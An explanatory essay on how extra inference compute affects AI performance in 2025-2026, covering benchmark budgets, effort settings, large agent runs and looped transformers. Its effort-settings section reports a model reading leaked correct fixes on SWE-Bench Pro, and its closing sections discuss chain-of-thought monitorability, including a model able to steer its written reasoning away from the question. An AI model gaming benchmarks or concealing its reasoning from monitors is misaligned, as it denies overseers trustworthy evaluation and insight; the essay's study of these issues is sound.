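Successor A costs eight times as much per task as the old model, but only because its tasks are eight times as long. Its developer could repeat that improvement many times without making AI uncompetitive with a person. Successor B costs 80 times as much per task, because its tasks are also eight times as long and it costs ten times as much relative to a person doing the same work. Another tenfold increase in that ratio would make it five times as expensive as the person.

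Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was like successor A. He thought the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, since they seemed to depend on spending much more relative to what a human would cost. His charts used made-up data to explain the idea, so they aren't evidence for this view.

A reader of the post replied that this should be easy to check by comparing how fast costs and time horizons double. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. If the horizon and the cost of a task at that horizon both double every six months, the model's cost stays the same share of the human cost. If the cost doubles every four months instead, after a year tasks at the horizon are four times as long and cost eight times as much, so the share has doubled.

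The right cost is hard to determine. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on tasks with known human completion times, has data on how well agents do at different budgets. Ord pointed out that in this data the most economical budget for newer models could be rising even per hour of human work, which would count against Greenblatt's position. Greenblatt answered that the low-budget results come from cutting agents off early. An agent that expects a large budget may leave an essential part of the job until late, so it would score much worse when cut off than if it had planned for a small budget from the start. A fair test would have to tell each agent its budget in advance and find the smallest budget it needs for tasks of each length.

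## Where longer reasoning helps, levels off or hurts: measurements of 2025 and 2026

A benchmark score depends partly on how many tokens the tester allows. A model that fails at a fixed budget may lack the ability or may have run out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tried to tell these two cases apart. They gave models far larger budgets than usual, recorded how many tokens each success took, and plotted performance against the budget.

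### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

The main experiment covered six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They worked on five benchmarks:

- FrontierMath, the mathematics problems on which OpenAI had tested o3
- Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from many fields
- TerminalBench, tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro, changes to real software projects
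- HealthBench, medical conversations with scoring rules written by doctors

McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two cybersecurity tests, which brought the number of models to 12.

The budgets ran from 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam to 100 million on a simulated cyberattack. These totals include everything the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent that makes 100 calls with 100,000 tokens of history in each uses 10 million tokens, even if it writes very little.

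To keep an attempt going that long, the software had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, then replaced that work with the summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if three in a row were equivalent. In the main experiment, each call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so the study measured the value of many rounds of work rather than one very long chain of thought.

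Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback, and five in which the software reported whether each answer was right. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This rule is generous when there is no feedback, because a user would not know which answer to take. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

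The table shows the average gain from exceeding the budgets other testers normally use. The last column shows this gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
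| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading, because the larger budget was only about 1.4 times the usual one and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench scores, by contrast, barely changed over a 600-fold increase in budget.

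The margins of error on the two large gains are almost as wide as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each was worth 8.3 points and the average gain comes to about one and a half problems. Some of those problems were public, and the newer models may have seen them in training.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if, at the largest budget, its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models tested on a set of 71 hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. In the 32-step simulated cyberattack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had stopped improving, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the much stronger Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed a large share of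 the steps.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. A budget large enough to measure one generation's full ability may therefore be too small for the next, and a tester who never raises it will underestimate progress.

The study is a better guide to the shape of these curves than to what models can do now. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 76 of the 89 tasks in an updated TerminalBench with one attempt at each.

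### Feedback, and ten attempts instead of one

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra answers added 25 points if the model was told it had been wrong and 9 if it was not. On SWE-Bench Pro, extra answers added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The effect of feedback on the other three benchmarks was not statistically significant.

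On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models got nearly all of this benefit from the first three or four answers and mostly repeated themselves after that. Without feedback, more than 90% of attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and few ran out of tokens, so a larger token budget would not have helped most of them.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. The ten attempts counted as a success if any of them was right:

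| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten attempts, same total | Total tokens at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

On HealthBench, an answer counted as right if it scored above the median. These percentages measure coverage, so a user would still have to pick out the right attempt. Picking it out is hardest on the two benchmarks with the largest gains, because no program can check a medical conversation or an expert's short answer.

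The last column shows how long an attempt must be before it is worth starting over. This length was about 22,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and nearly a million on FrontierMath. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten shorter attempts than with one long one.

### What newer models do with the tokens

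A newer model can improve on an older one in three ways. Suppose the old model solves a task in three out of five attempts, using 200,000 tokens each time. The new model might solve a harder task that the old one never solved, which McFadyen and colleagues call greater reach. It might solve the first task with 100,000 tokens, which is greater efficiency, or in all five attempts, which is greater reliability. To rule out lucky successes, the researchers counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two attempts.

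Reach improved on all six benchmarks that had enough tasks to analyse, reliability on five of them and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking puzzles, reach and reliability improved most on the harder tasks.

Efficiency did not clearly improve on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam, the two benchmarks with the largest gains from extra tokens. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same FrontierMath score. But Epoch AI counted the tokens needed to reach an overall score, while McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens per solved problem. Twelve problems are also too few to settle the question.

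### Evidence from published scores

Ruiloba Portilla studied the same trends using only published results. He grouped models by half-year of release and averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use. In every period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then stopped rising. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and, except on a test of reasoning over long documents, their scores generally peaked at a higher number of tokens. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend.

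The trade he measured on GPQA, in which about 14 times as many tokens made up for using a tenth of the training compute, therefore works only until the scores level off.

The models that used the most tokens were often different from those that used fewer, so this was not a controlled experiment. Some models also write at length because they are inefficient. The average score can therefore level off or fall as token use rises, even if every model would do better with more tokens. Scores also have to level off on a test that the best models have nearly solved.

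A cleaner comparison in the same analysis uses two open models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much training compute, and both have low, medium and high reasoning settings. The larger model scored higher at every budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The larger model's advantage was generally greater on harder tests, so more training makes longer thinking more valuable on difficult work.

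### Tasks where more thinking lowers accuracy

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one set of tests, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning. In the other, they specified no amount, collected five responses to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones.

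In the simplest task, the model is told that it has, say, an apple and an orange, and is asked how many fruits it has. Irrelevant statements about probability, or pieces of computer code, are inserted before the question. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, and to about 80% when the distraction was code. With five distractions and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest.

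OpenAI's o3 mostly ignored the distractions but had trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. In one, Gema and colleagues described a room in which at least two people probably share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. o3 tended to apply the mathematics of the birthday problem. It did better when they added irrelevant text, apparently because the text hid the resemblance.

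Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, it relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. The problem largely disappeared when the prompt included other students' habits and grades as examples.

When models choose how long to think, lower accuracy on longer responses may not mean that length caused the errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length under this condition, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles. The evidence that length itself does harm is stronger for the counting task, where Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning whether it chose the length or the researchers set the budget.

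Gema and colleagues built these tasks to expose failures, and longer reasoning did not cause the same harm on GSM8K or three other standard sets of arithmetic problems. In ordinary use, much overthinking only wastes money. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmless kind, in which the model keeps writing after reaching the right answer, from the kind in which further writing turns a right answer into a wrong one.

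### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, described the most widely reported failures. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

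On easy puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models while using fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer thinking tokens, though they were well below their 64,000-token limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on what longer thinking can do.

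Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that much of the collapse came from the design of the tests. One of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, but models still scored zero for not solving it. In the Tower of Hanoi, models had to list every move, and some stopped partway and wrote that the list was getting too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

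The length of the list explains some of the failures but not the earliest ones. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, far over the limit. But models were already failing at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, checked this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had difficulty at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs.

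Small mistakes can produce such a collapse without any sudden loss of ability. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.73% of the time and can't correct an error:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 84% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.0015% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation on a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, and gave the models the method. Accuracy fell as expected if random errors accumulate. This kind of reliability can improve greatly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million steps, without a mistake.

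Newer models have the same weakness when they work without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that required a set number of exact steps. At high effort, the model solved 10 out of 10 problems with 15 steps but only 3 out of 100 with 127 steps. When it could use tools to carry out the exact steps, it solved 50 out of 50 of the longer problems. Claude Opus 4.8 improved similarly with tools. A test that forbids tools therefore measures how accurately a model can carry out a procedure unaided, and is a poor guide to what the model can do with tools.

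### How success and length change with problem size

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy and reasoning length depend on problem size. They used five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models added lists of numbers, checked whether brackets matched, determined whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and looked up an item in a list. The lists had between 2 and 500 items.

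The chance of a correct answer fell exponentially with the number of items, n:

chance = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n / ν)

The start is the chance of a correct answer on the smallest problems, and the floor is the chance that remains on very large ones, for instance from guessing. The last quantity, ν, sets how slowly the chance falls as problems get larger. For addition, ν rose from about 26 in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest. If the start is 100% and the floor is zero, the smallest model adds 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied ν by only 1.6.

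Among correct answers, the length of the output grew as a power of the problem's size. In the lookup task, doubling the length of the list increased the output by 43% to 48%, measured in tokens. The larger models wrote about as much as the smaller ones for the same problem.

On these tasks, the number of tokens in a correct answer grows fairly slowly with problem size, while the number of attempts needed to get one can grow exponentially. A forecaster who looked only at the length of correct answers would badly underestimate how much computation large problems need. The evidence comes from one family of small models and four simple tasks, and none of the models could run code.

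### Effort settings

Many reasoning models now let the user choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. Developers build these settings in different ways, often by rewarding shorter answers in training, so "high" does not mean the same thing from one model to the next. Sun and colleagues compared the settings of eight models on four benchmarks.

Models usually solved more problems at higher effort, but failed on some they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, when GPT-5.6 Sol was raised from its second-highest setting to "extra high", it solved five tasks it had previously failed and failed eight it had previously solved. Chance could explain such losses. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting, and a model that solves a task half the time at both settings will appear to lose it in a quarter of comparisons. When they ran four trials per setting on another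 programming benchmark, losses were about as common as expected by chance.

The effect on cost is much clearer. On problems that a model solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, the average cost of such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent made nearly twice as many calls. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

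The original SWE-Bench Pro files include each project's history, which can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the highest setting. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's score at that setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of more thinking therefore came from looking up the answer, and the same leak may have affected other results on this benchmark.

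Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest setting and trying again at the highest only if a check shows that the answer is wrong. This policy matched or beat the highest setting for every model on every benchmark, with a typical saving of 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA. The comparison favours the policy because it gets a second attempt and a reliable checker, while the highest setting gets neither. Without a checker, users have little basis for choosing a setting. When the models chose their own setting from the description of the task, they did no better overall than a random choice.

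Tests from November 2026 show equally uneven effects:

- *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about physical devices. Higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.
- *Bench the Weights* (2026) gives agents 25 minutes to repair a faulty neural network. Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 28% at its top setting. GPT-6.2 Sol did about equally well at its lowest and highest settings.
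- *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort improved the overall scores of five out of six models, but all six got worse at handling conflict. They more often gave in to the other side.

Several of these differences are small enough to be noise, and a time limit penalises slow thinking. Still, they don't fit well with the idea that a user can get a better answer just by raising one setting.

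### Which tasks reward longer reasoning

Three properties of a task explain much of these results. One is whether the model can check its progress as it works. An agent trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether a command worked, and on those tests nearly every curve was still rising at tens of millions of tokens. In a HealthBench conversation the model cannot test its advice, and its scores stayed flat.

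Feedback on finished answers can make up for the lack of such checks. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, but their scores kept rising, and rose fastest when the software showed them which answers were wrong. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a wider set of studies, similarly concludes that extra computation works best when it produces different attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

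The third property is depth, meaning the number of steps that depend on earlier ones. Deep problems need long reasoning, but errors are more likely to accumulate over many steps if nothing checks them. So the same kind of model can gain from millions of tokens on a FrontierMath problem, where it can run code, and fail to list 255 simple moves without code. The type of puzzle also matters. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi, which repeats one simple pattern, and failed sooner on puzzles with many interacting constraints.

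On SWE-Bench Pro, agents gained almost nothing from a larger budget, even though they could run code. The usual budget was already very large, and the agents had no access to the tests used to grade them. Once their own checks passed, they had little basis for changing their answer.

Researchers had predicted much of this pattern. In 2022 Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps helped most on problems with several operations. A year later Villalobos and Atkinson expected extra inference to have the greatest scope where a computer can check many attempts with little computation, and gave programming as an example. Results on SWE-Bench Pro show that the subject of a task is a poor predictor of the benefit unless the model has access to the check. LeCun's argument that errors accumulate is wrong for long reasoning in general, but it describes the Tower of Hanoi results well.

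None of them predicted how steep the curves would be. A careful reader in 2023 could have predicted that extra tokens would help more with hacking puzzles than with medical advice. But that reader could not have learned from anything published by then that the curve for hacking puzzles would still be rising at 50 million tokens, while the curve for medical advice would flatten by 16,000.

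## Longer runs, many agents and reasoning outside text in 2026

Several models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the AI Security Institute's hacking puzzles, a length they may never have reached in training. In 2026 developers ran models for longer and in much larger teams. There was also evidence that year that models were doing more of their reasoning inside the network, where it leaves no text. For both reasons, the number of tokens a model writes is now a poorer measure of the computation behind its answer.

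### Improvement beyond the lengths seen in training

During reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems with a limit on how many tokens it can write. It gets no practice at using more than that, so extra tokens may not help it later. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes this case from compute extrapolation, in which a model trained on at most 100,000 tokens per problem keeps improving when given a million or a billion.

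Tillman measures it against the 99th percentile of compute, which is the amount N such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used N or less. The largest amount used on any training task would be a poor reference point, because a single unusually long attempt could set it. Suppose a run makes a million attempts of 10¹⁷ operations each and one of 10²¹. The long attempt takes just under 1% of the total compute, so N stays at 10¹⁷, which is reasonable, since a model learns little from one attempt. If the run instead included a thousand attempts of 10²⁰ operations, they would be only 0.1% of the attempts but half of the compute, and N would be 10²⁰.

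Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with what the earlier trend would have given. If f is a curve fitted to the results below N, the slope p at a larger amount of compute C satisfies

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

A slope of 1 means that extra compute helps as much as it did within the training range, and a slope of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. As an invented example, take a model for which N corresponds to 100,000 tokens, and whose accuracy below that point rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase:

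| Tokens per task | Multiple of N | Earlier trend, extended | Measured accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 40% | 40% | |
| 1 million | 10 | 50% | 46% | 0.6 |
| 10 million | 100 | 60% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 70% | 50% | 0.33 |

This model has a ceiling of about 100. Tillman suspects that many real ceilings are between 1,000 and a million, or don't exist. They are probably highest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where an AI model can easily detect that it has made some progress.

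Tillman thinks there is "pretty good evidence" that o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that laboratories began to master it only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Results from early 2025 fit the claim about o1 and R1. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped once DeepSeek raised its length limit, which suggests that the old limit had restricted its accuracy, and adding "Wait" to s1's reasoning soon stopped helping. Neither result directly tests o1 or R1 beyond their training range.

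The second part is harder to check because developers don't publish how much compute they spend per training task, so nobody outside the companies can say whether 50 million tokens is twice N or a thousand times N.

A long run can be split into shorter stretches of reasoning. The Institute's software had models summarise their work and continue from the summary, so each stretch could stay within the lengths seen in training while the total kept growing. Dividing the work among many agents has a similar effect. Tillman expects that better use of these summaries and better teamwork between agents will raise both the ceiling and the slope.

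### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, came from the largest run that any company has described. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

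OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems, the company set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. On Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it.

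The first important result came on one of the easier problems, the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

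Work on the problem took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens each, or about 41 tokens a second for 88 hours, with roughly three messages an hour. One agent writing at that speed would have needed a century. The run used many agents, and each also wrote at length, averaging about 200 times the longest response DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero in training. The total is more than 2,000 times what o3 used on each ARC-AGI puzzle at its larger budget.

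OpenAI has not disclosed the cost. At o1's 2024 price of $60 per million tokens, the output would cost $7.8 million, but the internal model has no public price and OpenAI's own costs would differ.

This was probably compute extrapolation, though OpenAI hasn't said how much compute its training tasks used. A hundred training steps as long as this 88-hour run, one after another, would take a year, and R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps. A developer probably couldn't have spent much of its training on tasks this long.

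The run provides little evidence of how quickly performance improves as agents are added, though, because OpenAI reported one success with 10,000 agents and no attempts at the same problem with 100 or 1,000. People also chose which problem to concentrate on, moved agents to it, and decided when groups should share ideas. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the model with a further trained version. Some of the credit for the result therefore belongs to human steering and the better model.

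Some of the credit may also belong to other mathematicians. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster said online that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found a blowup for the Euler equations. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied this and said the company's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. The company can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

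Mathematics suits a run of this size because Lean can check the result. Ten thousand agents produce many wrong ideas, and earlier experiments with repeated sampling had failed mostly at picking out the right answer. A team of the same size working on business strategy would have no such check.

Ordinary users can buy a much smaller version of the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, have five or six effort settings each. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that the Ultra setting uses about as much effort as Max, the one below it, but divides the work among four subagents. Raschka expected the two to get similar scores, with Ultra finishing sooner.

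The Navier–Stokes run resembles the "bureaucracies" of linked model calls that Kokotajlo predicted in 2021, though his date of 2025 was a year or so too early for a system on this scale. None of the earlier forecasts included a system close to its size.

### Looping the layers

A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends a token through some of its layers more than once. This lets it do more steps in sequence before it writes a token. The idea goes back to a 2018 paper on "Universal Transformers".

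In a September 2026 article, Raschka works through several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, has 22 layers. It runs each token's internal representation, a long list of numbers, through all 22 and then feeds the result back through the same layers. Each token therefore goes through 44 layers, though the model stores parameters for only 22. This takes less memory than 44 different layers would, but about as much computation. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation. Ouro-Thinking, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

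Other designs vary the number of loops. A 2025 research model with 3.5 billion parameters has two layers at the start, four in the middle that it repeats, and two at the end. Its developers trained it with a randomly chosen number of loops, so a user can choose the number when running it:

| Loops through the middle layers | Depth |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 |
| 32 | 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 |
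| 64 | 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 |

Looping scales inference without any extra text and helps on the same kinds of task as written reasoning. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, scores mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while arithmetic word problems and programming benefited from more. Another 2025 study cited by Raschka found that looping barely changed how much information a model could store but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems.

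Looping makes training modestly more efficient. SMELT, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary models with the same number of parameters and the same computation per token. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss. That is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22 times, compared with roughly ten times for reasoning training.

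Looping can also reduce how much text a model needs to write. The longest chain of dependent steps in an answer is roughly the model's depth, or number of layers, times the number of tokens it writes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do up to a million steps in sequence. If it ran every layer twice, it could do the same number with 5,000 tokens. Whether real models shorten their reasoning this way depends on how developers train them. A fixed number of loops only multiplies the depth by a fixed amount, so a problem that needs a hundred times as many steps still needs far more text.

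### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news outlet *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth. The report cited an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed. Developers read a model's chain of thought to check whether it is planning something it shouldn't, and they have less to read when the model does more of its reasoning inside the network. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

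OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 must still write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops, but his figure would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses loops, but he attributes most of its improvement to better training and data. OpenAI had not confirmed the report by early December.

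OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes almost nothing. OpenAI tested informativeness by having a second model read each model's chain of thought and answer questions about what that model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. The second model did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's for most lengths of reasoning. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but in two of the tests its reasoning was still less informative.

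The system card also reports how much Astra can do with no written reasoning. The AI Security Institute gave models competition mathematics problems, made them answer at once and measured their time horizons (in human working time, at a 50% success rate):

| Model | Time horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.6 minutes |
| Astra | 30.9 minutes |

Astra's result may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in its training data. Even so, a more than eightfold increase between successive models is very large. A doubling of depth could have contributed to it, but the two figures aren't enough to determine how much, because one is in human minutes and the other is in network layers.

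The Institute found that a reader could still generally follow the reasoning Astra writes out, though its style was more compressed than Sol's and it had more unclear phrases.

Astra is also better at following instructions about its chain of thought. When OpenAI asked models to avoid certain words in their reasoning, or to write it all in lower case, Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, when told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the written text played no visible part in finding it.

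### Why models write down less of their reasoning

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, examined what makes a model's written reasoning less useful to a reader. It measured two contributors, how well the model performs without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could both increase control. Some changes of architecture and lower perplexity in the base model improved performance without written reasoning.

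Perplexity expresses the pretraining loss in another form, as e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of seven means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.0, and the 1.87 expected from ten times the computation corresponds to about 6.5. Developers have been trying to lower perplexity since the first language models. If lower perplexity lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out, ordinary progress in training will keep making written reasoning less necessary. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and asks every leading laboratory to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

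The November study qualifies what OpenAI had told its critics in September. Pachocki said then that the usefulness of written reasoning was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that did not depend on architecture. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports a similar statement from Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, who attributed the decline to more intelligent models. The system card ruled out architecture as the main cause only for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The November study lists some architectural changes among the things that help a model do without written reasoning. That doesn't show that loops caused Astra's result, but architecture can no longer be dismissed as irrelevant.

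OpenAI's explanation is not very reassuring even if it is right, because a company can decide not to use loops but is unlikely to stop making its models more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, makes this point and predicts that reading the chain of thought is unlikely to remain useful for another year unless developers find a way to improve it. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model is well aligned, but it has not said what the limit is.

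Training might reverse some of the loss. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had been deliberately made less informative, for example by compressing it. All three improved. Nobody has yet reported whether this works on a model of Astra's size.

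### What people had expected of written reasoning

R1's readable reasoning had been a surprise, and some researchers soon warned that it might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (July 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. One reason they gave was that nobody grades the chain of thought directly during reinforcement learning. Much like the numbers inside the network, it changes in whatever way produces better answers, and nothing requires it to stay clear.

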